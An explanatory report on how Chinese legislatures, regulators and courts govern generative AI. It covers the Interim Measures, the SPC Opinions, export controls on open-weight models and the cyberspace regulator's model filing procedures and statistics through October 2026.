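# How Chinese courts and regulators steer generative AI development and safety

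## The bodies that make the rules and how far each rule binds

China has no general law on artificial intelligence. It governs generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound or video on request) through older statutes on cybersecurity and data, ministry rules, technical standards, and court judgments in disputes over what the software produces. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) cites figures from the China Internet Network Information Center that put the market at more than 700 million users in June 2026, up 98 million in six months, and 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields.

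The best-known ministry rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the Interim Measures), which has been in force since 15 August 2023 and covers services open to the public. Chinese authorities have written around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. Texts with near-identical titles can differ greatly in legal force, depending mostly on who issued them and by what procedure.

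### Who makes and applies the rules

The National People's Congress (NPC), the legislature, passes statutes. The full congress meets once a year, and its Standing Committee handles most bills in between. The Standing Committee can also demand that lower-level texts be corrected if they conflict with a statute, through a procedure called recording and review. Its annual legislative plan, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度立法工作计划* (2026), commits it to making those corrections faster and firmer. The State Council, China's cabinet, ranks below the legislature. It issues administrative regulations and prepares many of the bills that the Standing Committee considers.

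The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), takes the lead on generative AI. It led the drafting of most AI-specific rules, runs the filing and security assessment procedures, and coordinates enforcement, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. In April 2026 it began a nationwide campaign against AI applications that had skipped mandatory filing, reviewed content poorly or failed to label AI output, and in June it opened a public channel for complaints. The CAC also serves as the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. This Party role probably gives it more weight with companies than its formal rank would suggest.

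The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) has a different job, which is to build up the industry. It helps write standards and was one of the agencies behind the 2026 rules on ethics review of AI projects. The State Administration for Market Regulation polices competition and consumer protection, including false claims about what an AI product can do. It also oversees standard-setting, at home and increasingly abroad. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) reports the regulator's tally: 29 general standards and 49 for particular sectors, plus a proposed international guideline on generative AI risks such as deepfakes. Such standards bind developers in China only if a domestic rule adopts them. Two other bodies have smaller roles. The Ministry of Public Security pursues AI-enabled fraud and other crimes, and the National Development and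 Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, has begun to publicly advocate a future AI law.

TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, drafts the security standards for generative AI under the CAC's guidance. It is not a regulator and cannot fine a company or shut down a service, but regulators use its drafts to judge whether a company has complied.

The Supreme People's Court is China's highest court and supervises the courts below it. Three specialised internet courts, in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou, hear online disputes and issued several of the first Chinese judgments on generative AI. They are trial courts, so a losing party can appeal.

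### From statute to voluntary framework

Statutes have the most force. The most important for AI are the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law and the Civil Code, whose liability rules courts apply between private parties. Administrative regulations from the State Council come next. Legal 500 lists none devoted to AI, although the State Council's 2026 plan includes a revision of the general regulation on internet information services, which the CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security are to draft.

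Most Chinese AI rules, including the Interim Measures, are departmental rules, which ministries issue and which rank below statutes and State Council regulations. They are binding law, even with "interim" or "trial" in the title. Under the Legislation Law, a ministry may not impose new duties on companies without a basis in a statute or a State Council regulation. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, the only penalties it can create on its own authority are warnings, public criticism and capped fines. It also cannot create a licensing requirement by rule, which helps explain why the CAC calls its procedure for new models "filing". The Interim Measures repeatedly refer to the cybersecurity, data and privacy statutes because the heavier powers come from those laws.

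In civil cases, too, a departmental rule has less legal force than a statute. A judge deciding a damages claim must base the decision on statutes and formal judicial interpretations, but can use a departmental rule to support the reasoning. A provider (whoever offers the AI service to users) that breaches the Interim Measures therefore does not automatically lose a lawsuit, though the breach may well help the claimant.

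Ministries also issue measures by notice, without the full procedure for departmental rules, as they did with the 2025 measures on labelling AI-generated content. Provincial and city congresses can pass local regulations, which bind within their territory, and some have begun to do so for AI. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), a report in the magazine Liaowang, presents these local efforts as exploratory work for future national safety rules.

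National technical standards are either mandatory (marked GB) or recommended (marked GB/T). The main mandatory standard in this field is GB 45438-2025, which specifies how companies must label AI-generated content. A company doesn't break the law merely by ignoring a recommended standard, but regulators and industry refer to these standards widely when they assess compliance. If a regulator will not accept a filing without test results in the form that a GB/T standard describes, the recommendation becomes, in effect, a requirement for doing business.

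Voluntary frameworks have the least force. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, classifies AI risks and suggests responses to them. It places no legal obligations on developers, but Legal 500 credits it with influencing later rules and standards, so it is evidence of where Chinese regulators may go next.

### What a court document can and cannot settle

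The Supreme People's Court can issue formal judicial interpretations, which have legal force and which judges cite in decisions much as they cite statutes. The Court's procedural rules reserve a few titles for them, such as "interpretation", "provisions" and "reply", and the Court must submit each interpretation to the NPC Standing Committee for recording and review. The Court also publishes policy documents, often titled "opinions", to tell lower courts how to approach a class of cases. A judge can draw on a policy document to explain a decision, but the decision's legal basis must be a statute or a formal interpretation.

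The most important court text on AI is a policy document. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court, China's top court, released 24 articles of guidance on AI disputes (the SPC Opinions), covering matters from impersonation to self-driving cars. Its launch statement, *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), presents them as the Court's first such text and as a way to make full use of existing statutes while China has no dedicated AI law. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026) quotes a member of the adjudication committee, the Court's highest decision-making body, calling the SPC Opinions a "normative document", a term the Court uses for guidance short of a formal interpretation. In Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), the legal scholar Sun Haoliang similarly says that the Opinions adapt existing law to AI disputes and give judges a framework without creating a separate body of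 rules.

The guidance still carries weight. The adjudication committee reviewed the draft article by article, and appeal judges also work from it, so a trial judge who disregards it runs a real risk of reversal. The Court deliberately did not address whether AI output can have copyright or when training on protected works is fair use, because its drafters judged that courts had too little experience to settle these questions. They intend to guide lower courts on such points through reference cases and a question-and-answer service for judges, and to write firmer rules later.

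A single judgment binds only the parties to it, because China has no general doctrine of binding precedent. The Supreme People's Court designates a small number of "guiding cases" that lower courts must take into account in similar disputes, and it maintains a database of reference cases for judges to consult. Other judgments influence later courts only as far as their reasoning is persuasive. In early copyright cases, for example, the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in an AI-generated image because the user had exercised enough creative control, while courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused protection for other images because people had contributed too little. Different facts explain part of the split, but neither the Suzhou court nor the Shanghai court had to adopt the Beijing court's view of how much prompting amounts to authorship.

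### From the 2022 algorithm rules to late 2026

The first rules dealt with recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose which posts or videos a user sees. They created the algorithm filing registry, which the generative AI rules later built on. Since then regulators have mostly issued a separate text for each new technology or use, which Legal 500 calls a "small-incision" approach.

| Date | Event | Does it bind companies? |
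|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Provisions on recommendation algorithms take effect | Yes |
| January 2023 | Provisions on "deep synthesis" (AI-made or AI-altered media) take effect | Yes |
| August 2023 | Interim Measures take effect | Yes |
| 2024 | TC260 publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework | No |
| September 2025 | Labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 take effect | Yes |
| January 2026 | Amended Cybersecurity Law takes effect, with an article on AI | The AI article sets no detailed duties |
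| March 2026 | Trial measures on AI ethics review take effect | Yes |
| July 2026 | Interim measures on human-like AI companion services take effect | Yes |
| September 2026 | Supreme People's Court releases the SPC Opinions | Indirectly, by guiding judges |

Rulemaking has sped up, with four of the nine entries dating from 2026. The rules first covered what the public reads and sees, and now also cover how people relate to AI companions and how organisations review their own research. A draft on digital virtual humans was still out for consultation at the time of Legal 500's survey.

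### The AI article in the Cybersecurity Law

Only one entry in that table, the amended Cybersecurity Law, is a statute. When the legislature took up the amendment in October 2025, its spokesman Wang Xiang said it aimed to address the new challenges that AI brings to the online environment while promoting the technology's orderly development (Cao, 2025, *China plans to revise Cybersecurity Law to address challenges imposed by AI*). The amendment added Article 20. Under its first paragraph, as translated in *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowhig, 2026), the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, advances training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, strengthens risk monitoring and "security supervision", and promotes the use of AI.

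The state is the subject of all those verbs, and the paragraph gives developers no instructions, so a company has nothing specific to breach. But a ministry needs a statutory basis before it can impose new duties, and a sentence in a statute about AI risk and supervision gives the CAC a firmer legal basis for future rules than it had in 2023. Zou Xuegeng, the law professor whose commentary Cowhig translates, reads the article as confirming in statute an approach that regulators had already worked out in the deep synthesis provisions and the Interim Measures. It is unclear how broadly a ministry could interpret the wording. "Security supervision" is a broad phrase, but it falls well short of an express power to license models or stop a training run.

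### Where a comprehensive AI law stands

Chinese scholars have drafted dedicated AI laws that would grant such powers. A model law led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences would create a specialised AI regulator, set separate duties for foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other products run) and require licences for high-risk activities. A rival draft from China University of Political Science and Law would regulate AI according to risk, with closer oversight of advanced systems. Neither draft has legal effect, and the government has not published one of its own.

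The State Council first announced in 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023). Its 2024 plan was to send a draft to the legislature that year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). The 2025 plan used vaguer language about promoting legislative work, and in March 2026 the Standing Committee was still promising further research, as China Daily's *Emerging sectors in legislative focus* (2026) reported.

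On 11 May 2026, the State Council and the Standing Committee released their plans for the year. The State Council now committed to accelerating "comprehensive" AI legislation, which Zhang, in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean*, described as the first official confirmation that such a law was on the way. But the State Council's plan, as translated in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan*, lists 14 draft laws for submission and a longer group in preparation, with no AI law in either. The Standing Committee scheduled 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. Its plan includes AI only under "preparatory" projects, for which the bodies concerned are to carry out research and drafting, and the committee will schedule a review if circumstances allow.

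Since the summer, officials have repeated the promise of an AI law without giving a date. At the end of July an NDRC spokesman said the government would speed up the law, as the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reported. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, made a similar promise about "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and added a plan for safety standards across the whole life of an AI system. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported the remarks and noted that China still had no unified AI statute. Three days later the Standing Committee closed its session. It ratified an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, but Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists no AI law among the new laws.

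The legislature can move quickly once it has a text. The anti-corruption law it adopted at that session, on 6 November, had its first reading only in late August, as Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. The delay to the AI law therefore seems to come more from the drafting, where ministries would have to agree on its contents, than from the legislature's calendar.

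## Deciding which duties apply to a model or service

China does not yet have a general AI law, so a developer working out its obligations starts with the 24 articles of the Interim Measures. Their duties apply to generative AI services offered to the public, and no article sets a threshold for training compute, parameter count or test scores. The provider of a weak public chatbot therefore has more duties under the Interim Measures than a developer that uses a much stronger model only in-house.

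### Who falls within Article 2

Article 2, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), covers generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, so whether the rules apply depends on where the users are. They apply to a foreign company that serves mainland users, and if its service breaks them, Article 20 directs the CAC to have other bodies take "technical measures", which in practice usually means blocking. The Interim Measures do not apply to a Chinese company that serves only users abroad, though data and export rules may.

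Under Article 22, a provider can be an organisation or an individual, regardless of who trained the model. The definition includes supply through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software call the model.

Article 2 also exempts companies, universities, research institutes, industry associations and public cultural bodies from the Interim Measures when they develop or use generative AI but have not offered a service to the mainland public. Han Kun (2023), a Chinese law firm, summarises the exempt activities as research and internal applications. The firm adds in its Chinese-language commentary that the exemption greatly lightened the compliance burden during model development and eased the worries of companies that wanted to use generative AI in their office work.

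The exemption is only from the Interim Measures. A company that trains a model on customers' personal data must still comply with the Personal Information Protection Law, and copyright owners can still sue. The exemption also ends at launch. Article 7's rules on training data apply to "providers", and a developer becomes a provider only when it opens a service, by which time most of the training is over. A laboratory that expects to launch a service would therefore be wise to choose its data and keep records of it as if the rules already applied.

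The Interim Measures do not define "the public". The term clearly includes users of a chatbot with open sign-up and excludes a company's own staff using an internal tool. It is less clear whether it includes registered patients using a hospital's assistant, or several thousand testers in an invitation-only trial.

### What a provider must do

Under Article 4, providers and users must uphold the "core socialist values", the Party's official list of civic virtues, and must not generate material that existing law bans. Its examples include incitement to subvert the state, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online information content, which puts it legally closer to a publisher than to a telephone company.

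Article 4 requires effective measures to prevent discrimination at every stage, from designing the algorithm and selecting training data to running the service. The protected characteristics are ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, profession and health. Because the duty is to take precautions, one biased answer is probably not a breach in itself.

Article 7 requires providers to use data and foundation models from lawful sources, to respect other people's intellectual property, and to have consent or another legal ground for using any personal information in the training data. They must also work to make the training data more truthful, accurate, objective and diverse. When people label data by hand, Article 8 requires clear labelling rules, training for the labellers and spot checks of their work.

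Several duties protect users. A provider must sign a service agreement with registered users, state the service's intended users and uses, and take steps to keep minors from becoming dependent on it. It may not collect unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keep or share inputs that identify a user. It must also answer requests to see, correct or delete personal data, label images and video as AI-generated, and keep the service stable.

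Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal output to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. If users are breaking the law through the service, the provider must warn them, restrict them or cut them off, and must also keep records and report the activity. Article 15 requires an accessible complaints channel with published procedures and response times, but lets the provider set those times.

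Regulators get their most detailed information about a model through inspections under Article 19. The provider must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and must supply technical support. Officials must keep what they learn confidential. Because these duties apply to providers, regulators cannot use Article 19 to inspect a model that its developer has never offered to the public.

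### The trigger for security assessment and filing

Most of these duties apply to every provider, but Article 17 requires security assessment and algorithm filing only for services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". The phrase comes from 2018 rules on online platforms, which applied it to forums, microblogs, chat groups, livestreams and other services where people could express opinions or organise. A chatbot answers one person at a time, so a narrow reading of the phrase would exempt much of generative AI from both requirements.

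Regulators have not read the phrase narrowly. China Daily's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026) reports that a specialist model from the Ministry of Water Resources went through the generative AI filing process, although water management is unlikely to lead to mass mobilisation. In September and October 2026, the CAC completed 133 new filings, three of them for services that run on the user's phone, according to its *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October, the totals were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered applications.

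These totals do not show how many public services remain outside the system, and some organisations may file out of caution or because customers expect a filing number. The CAC's notice keeps the qualifying phrase from Article 17, so a provider could still argue that the phrase does not cover its product. But relying on that argument would be a considerable risk for a company whose product is open to the public.

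### How the July 2023 text softened the April draft

The CAC published a draft for comment on 11 April 2023, four months before the final rules took effect. Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, give the full text in Chinese and English. The main changes were these:

| Subject | April draft | July final text |
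|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research and development arguably included (Art. 2) | Research, development and use exempt if there is no service to the mainland public (Art. 2) |
| Accuracy of output | Output must be true and accurate (Art. 4) | Provider takes effective measures to improve accuracy and reliability (Art. 4) |
| Assessment and filing | All services to the public (Art. 6) | Services with public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity (Art. 17) |
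| Quality of training data | Provider must be able to ensure it (Art. 7) | Provider takes effective measures to improve it (Art. 7) |
| User identity | Users must give their real identity (Art. 9) | Service agreement with registered users instead (Art. 9) |
| Over-reliance | Precautions for all users (Art. 10) | Precautions for minors (Art. 10) |
| Profiling from user inputs | Banned (Art. 11) | No express ban (Art. 11) |
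| Non-compliant output | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means (Art. 15) | Correct by retraining or similar means, with no deadline, and report to the authorities (Art. 14) |
| Penalties where no statute provides one | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension or termination and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (Art. 20) | Warnings and correction orders, then suspension (Art. 21) |

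The changes to the accuracy and data quality requirements probably mattered most to developers. Language models sometimes produce false statements, so no company could have promised that its model's output would always be true. Under the final wording, a provider that tests and filters its model can comply even if some errors get through.

The change in scope may be smaller than it looks. Huang and colleagues translate the draft as covering research and development as well as public services, but the Chinese sentence can also be read more narrowly, as covering only companies that developed or used generative AI products to serve the public. On that reading, the draft did not cover pure research, and the exemption only made this clear.

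The draft's filing rule required all public services to go through the 2018 assessment procedure, although regulators had written that procedure only for services with public opinion attributes or mobilisation capacity. The final version limits the requirement to those services (Library of Congress, 2023). Regulators have since interpreted this category broadly, so the change exempted fewer services in practice than the wording suggests.

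Some deletions also had limited effect because other laws had similar requirements. The Cybersecurity Law has its own real-name rule for services such as messaging and online posting, and regulators can still impose the fines in the cybersecurity, data and privacy statutes. The rules became stricter in a few ways, with a new duty to report illegal output to the authorities and new articles on foreign services and on permits and foreign investment.

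Commentators emphasize different reasons for the softening. The law firm Han Kun, which had published a commentary on the draft in May 2023 setting out practical difficulties and suggesting changes, later concluded that the drafters had taken up public comments. The accounting firm PwC also credited the feedback in its August 2023 briefing, but added that the new provisions show China's ambitions in international competition. The law firm Zhong Lun, in its article-by-article comparison, interpreted the final text as a sign that the state wanted to encourage the industry and give it a permissive environment.

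Another possibility is that other ministries pressed for changes. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other bodies joined it in issuing the final rules, including the NDRC, MIIT and the science ministry, which all have an interest in growing the industry. The final text added two articles on promoting innovation, computing infrastructure and public training data, and another that gives each ministry a part in supervision. According to the order issuing the rules, a CAC executive meeting approved them on 23 May, thirteen days after comments closed, and the seven bodies issued them on 10 July. If the text approved in May was already the softer one, the CAC had accepted the changes early. The order does not record whether or how the text changed in the seven weeks between approval and issue.

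These accounts are compatible. The drafters learned from the consultation which duties were unworkable, but the CAC was free to ignore the comments. Pressure to support the industry, from inside or outside the CAC, more convincingly explains why it acted on them. Legal limits do not explain why the drafters dropped the fine, because a ministry may create a capped fine by rule.

### Three cases the text mostly settles

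A chatbot open to the mainland public is the simplest case. Its operator is a provider and owes all the duties above. Because regulators read Article 17 broadly, the operator should also expect to complete a security assessment and model filing before launch.

The exemption covers internal company tools, so a bank can run a model that drafts reports for its own staff without filing it, however capable the model is. The bank becomes a provider if it opens the same tool to customers. The company that supplies the model is a provider under Article 22 if it sells API access openly, but the text does not clearly cover a supplier that contracts privately with one client for internal use.

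When an app runs on another firm's model, the app's operator is a provider because it offers the service, and the model's developer is usually one too because it supplies the API. If the model already has a filing, the operator can use a lighter procedure and register with the local cyberspace office. The CAC requires the operator to display the model's name and its filing or registration number prominently. The developer may also have to file its algorithm under the deep synthesis provisions. According to Han Kun's 2026 overview of AI rules, those provisions require algorithm filing from both technical supporters and service providers if the service has public opinion attributes or mobilisation capacity.

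Apps that call a foreign model that has no Chinese filing cannot use the lighter route. On 31 July 2023, before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services, Han Kun reported that August. In its notice to developers, the operator cited licensing requirements for deep synthesis technology, including a permit from MIIT.

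### Open weights published for download

It is uncertain whether publishing a model's weights (its trained parameters) online counts as providing a service to the public under the Interim Measures, which do not mention open weights. The developer gives people the means to generate content, but they run the model on their own computers.

The argument that the rules don't cover publishing model weights rests on the word "service". Many of the duties depend on a continuing relationship with users. A publisher has no user inputs to protect, cannot suspend a user who breaks the law, and cannot stop generation on a machine it does not control. Someone who only publishes weights could also argue that they have developed generative AI without providing a service, which the exemption allows.

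Article 22 could, however, be read to cover open releases. It defines generative AI technology to include models themselves, and it says that a provider may supply a service through an API "and other means". A regulator could argue that downloads are among these other means. This reading is strained, because the other means must still deliver a generative AI service, but the wording does not rule it out.

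The uncertainty applies only to developers that publish weights and do nothing more. A developer that also runs a public chatbot or API on the same model is a provider for that service. Anyone who downloads the weights and uses them to run a public service in mainland China is also a provider, with duties that a developer who only publishes weights may avoid. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, observes that China's rules are unusually well developed for generative AI services hosted within the country. He is confident that Beijing could stop companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means, but argues that it has not yet decided how to balance openness against control.

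*China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts were warning in July 2026 that a regulatory shift might be imminent. On 16 October, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry proposed new export controls, which would add 23 AI technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports, including some relating to large models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. It was open for comment until 15 November.

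Unlike the Interim Measures, the proposed export controls depend partly on a model's capability. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) identifies leading models as a main target. The proposals also distinguish between technology and services. They cover deploying restricted models overseas but exclude access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A foreign customer could therefore keep using a Chinese model online, but transferring the same model to the customer's own servers could fall under the controls.

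One part of the announcement took effect at once. Until the revised catalogue comes into force, exporters must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let control of its domestic owner pass to a foreign party. They must identify the recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use. The ministry's list of cases does not name open-source release, but MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had completed the registration required to open-source several recent and forthcoming models and license them overseas, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). DeepSeek, whose open-weight models have users around the world, had also registered by 22 October, according to a state-media-affiliated account cited in ChinaTechNews's *China won’t stop its AI from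 going global, but it wants control* (2026).

The planned treatment of open releases is lenient. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said that open-sourcing AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, which in most cases would let companies export as soon as they filed. According to the same statement, the ministries propose to ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and to restrict exports of technology for finding software vulnerabilities with AI. For most open-weight developers, the immediate change is that the state learns of a release before it happens. Registration does not make the publisher a provider under the Interim Measures, and the announcement does not require a safety test of the model for registration.

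## Filing a model with the cyberspace regulator

A company that opens a chatbot to the Chinese public may have to complete up to three procedures: algorithm filing, model filing and application registration. Of these, Article 17 of the Interim Measures names only algorithm filing, which it combines with a security assessment. The CAC developed the other two in practice. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a post by Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024. One lawyer said that practice had come first and formal law might follow. Others described the procedures as poorly formalised and constantly changing, so some details from 2024 may be out of date.

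### Three procedures

The industry bureau of Guangzhou, the capital of Guangdong province, explains all three in its guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. The table draws on this guide and the CAC's notices.

| | Algorithm filing | Model filing | Application registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must use it | Services with public opinion attributes or mobilisation capacity that use recommendation or deep synthesis algorithms | Providers of public generative AI services that run their own model, or a model nobody has filed | Operators of public products that call a filed model directly |
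| What they submit | Signed commitment, account of how the company manages algorithm safety, self-assessment report, text for publication | Filing form, security assessment report, service agreement, privacy policy, data labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions, test accounts | Similar material, without the security assessment report |
| Who reviews it | The CAC | The provincial cyberspace office, then the CAC | The local cyberspace office |
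| What the public sees | Filing number, how the algorithm works, where the company uses it and why | Name of the service, company and filing number | Name of the product, company and registration number |

Algorithm filing is the oldest and easiest of the three. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after its service starts. The regulator first verifies the company's identity, then collects details of the algorithm and the products that use it. The lawyers who spoke to Bit Wise regarded the process as largely a formality. Baidu filed twice for its Ernie model, once as the service provider for its consumer app and website, and once as the "technical supporter" of products for business clients.

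Model filing is much more demanding than algorithm filing because officials test the model before launch. Algorithm filing still applies, and *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) calls the combination "dual filing". In its example, a company whose product contains a generative model, a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm makes a model filing for the generative model and algorithm filings for the other two. However, the deep synthesis provisions have their own algorithm filing requirement, so a cautious developer would make an algorithm filing for the generative model too.

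Application registration is for products built on a model that someone has already filed. *企业AI备案了吗？* (Zhu and Lü, 2026), an article for the law firm Jincheng Tongda, describes a company that added a filed model to its product through an API and assumed that the developer's filing covered it. Local inspectors told the company to complete its own procedure. According to the two lawyers, regulators learn from registration who runs the new product, which model it calls, what it does and how the operator handles app-level safety.

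On 9 November 2026 the CAC opened a single online system for generative AI, algorithm, deep synthesis and blockchain filings. It closed the separate algorithm and blockchain systems the same day, according to its notice *关于互联网新技术新应用信息服务备案系统上线的通告* (2026). The notice doesn't change who must file.

### From self-assessment to a filing number

To file a model, a company first gets a filing form from the provincial cyberspace office. It then assesses the model using the tests in the national security standard, translated in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, and writes up the results. It must also prepare its list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

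According to the Guangzhou guide, the company must give officials two kinds of test account, one with the company's content moderation switched on and one with it off. Officials can compare the two to tell whether the model itself refuses a forbidden request or a separate filter catches the answer. The difference matters if a filter later fails, or if another company builds on the same model with weaker filters.

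The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If either falls short, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model following the office's comments, and resubmits. Once the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the CAC, which reviews the documents again and does its own technical review. A company that passes receives a filing number and is added to the public list, while one that fails at this stage must file again.

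In 2024, Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether provincial offices tested models themselves or just forwarded the paperwork. The Guangzhou guide shows that the provincial stage includes testing, at least in Guangdong. Some of the lawyers said that the CAC had contracted tests out to other organisations, which they did not name.

The length of the filing process is hard to predict. The Guangzhou guide sets no deadline for any step. The 2022 algorithm provisions give regulators 30 working days to act on a complete set of documents, but that limit does little for a company that has to retune its model and resubmit. Bit Wise found that the process could involve several rounds of further training, and suggested that some companies might be stuck in it for a long time. A developer that announces a launch date before it has a filing number therefore risks missing that date.

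The CAC does not publish rejections or the reasons for them, so information about common problems comes from practitioners. Some applications are sent back for inadequate documents and others for inadequate answers from the model. Everyone interviewed for Bit Wise expected "content security", meaning control of politically sensitive and otherwise banned material, to be the main concern.

The CAC is also more cautious about products that rely on software or servers abroad, according to Yin and colleagues, who practise at the law firm Fangda Partners. Such services often lack Chinese cybersecurity certification and controls on sensitive content, and they lie outside Chinese jurisdiction. Foreign companies can still complete a filing, as Apple did in July 2026 for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on its phones, through a subsidiary in Shanghai. The same batch included Samsung and five Chinese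 phone makers, as Sina's *苹果Apple智能完成备案* (2026) reports. According to its headline, the features were still some way from reaching users, so a completed filing doesn't mean an immediate launch.

### What the regulator learns about a model

By the end of a successful filing, the CAC knows a good deal about how a service handles content. The company has described its algorithm and training data and submitted its data-labelling rules and list of blocked words, and officials have tested the model themselves. According to Yin and colleagues, dual filing also obliges developers to disclose their risk management, data protection, record keeping and human oversight, along with assessments of accuracy and cybersecurity.

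Much of the filing is the company's own account. Officials can use test accounts to check how the model answers, but they would need an inspection under Article 19 to confirm where the training data came from or whether the company had a right to use it.

The filing materials listed in the Guangzhou guide include API details and test accounts but not the model's weights. Officials can therefore question the model as a user would, with and without filters, but they do not get the weights they would need to study its internal workings. The guide also lists no tests for severe risks, such as whether the model could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. Officials may run undisclosed tests, though nothing the lawyers told Bit Wise suggests they do.

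The timing of filing also limits what regulators learn, because a company has usually finished training the model before it files. The CAC gets no information from the filing about a stronger model that the company uses only in-house.

The public learns far less than the CAC about a filed model. It sees only an entry on a list, not the assessment report or test results, so outside researchers cannot check how strict the review was. An algorithm filing at least produces a short public description of what the algorithm is for and how it works.

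### When a filed model changes

Under Article 17, generative AI follows the older registry's procedures for changing and cancelling a filing. The 2022 provisions give a company ten working days to report a change in the information it filed. This rule works well enough for a new company name or product, but how it applies to a language model is less clear, because the developer may retrain the model several times a year while keeping the same name.

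Zhu and Lü also discuss companies that modify a model someone else has filed. In their view, writing prompts, connecting the model to a library of documents or setting the format of its answers does not normally affect its status, so the company can use application registration. If the company trains the model substantially or alters its structure, and ends up controlling what is in effect a separate model, it may need its own model filing. The two lawyers note that no public rule sets how much fine-tuning triggers this requirement. They would look at whether the weights have changed, whether the model's abilities have changed materially, who controls it and who is responsible for its output.

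By that reasoning, a major new version from the original developer should also go back to the regulator. The published figures suggest that developers rarely file new versions as formal changes. The CAC recorded one changed filing in September and October 2026, when its list already had more than 1,100 services. Large Chinese developers replace their models every few months, so most updates must either enter the list as new filings or go ahead without a published change. The CAC's totals do not show which happens more often. If updates often go ahead without a published change, a filing number may remain in use long after the developer has replaced the version that officials tested.

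Bit Wise's sources said the CAC stays in informal contact with providers after launch, much as it does with social media platforms. Some companies also go back to the regulator when they extend a service. In November 2026 Apple completed a filing to add iPads and laptops to Apple Intelligence, according to a headline listed with Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

### How the numbers have grown

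The list of filed services was empty when the Interim Measures took effect in August 2023 and had grown to 190 a year later. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the figures for 2025, and the totals for the end of 2024 can be calculated from these by subtraction. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) covers January and February 2026, and a later entry in the tracker covers March and April. Yicai reported the next two rounds in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

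| Period | New model filings | New registrations | Total filings | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 2024 | 302 | 105 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 330 | 748 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 46 | 796 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 49 | 868 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 68 | 988 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 133 | 1,112 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 224 | 1,245 | 955 |

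New models were filed at about the same rate in September and October 2026 as in late 2025. GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025) gives totals of 611 filings and 306 registrations on 1 November 2025, which implies 137 filings and 129 registrations in the last two months of that year. January and February 2026 were unusually quiet, probably in part because of the Lunar New Year holiday, so measuring from the start of 2026 exaggerates the growth in both procedures.

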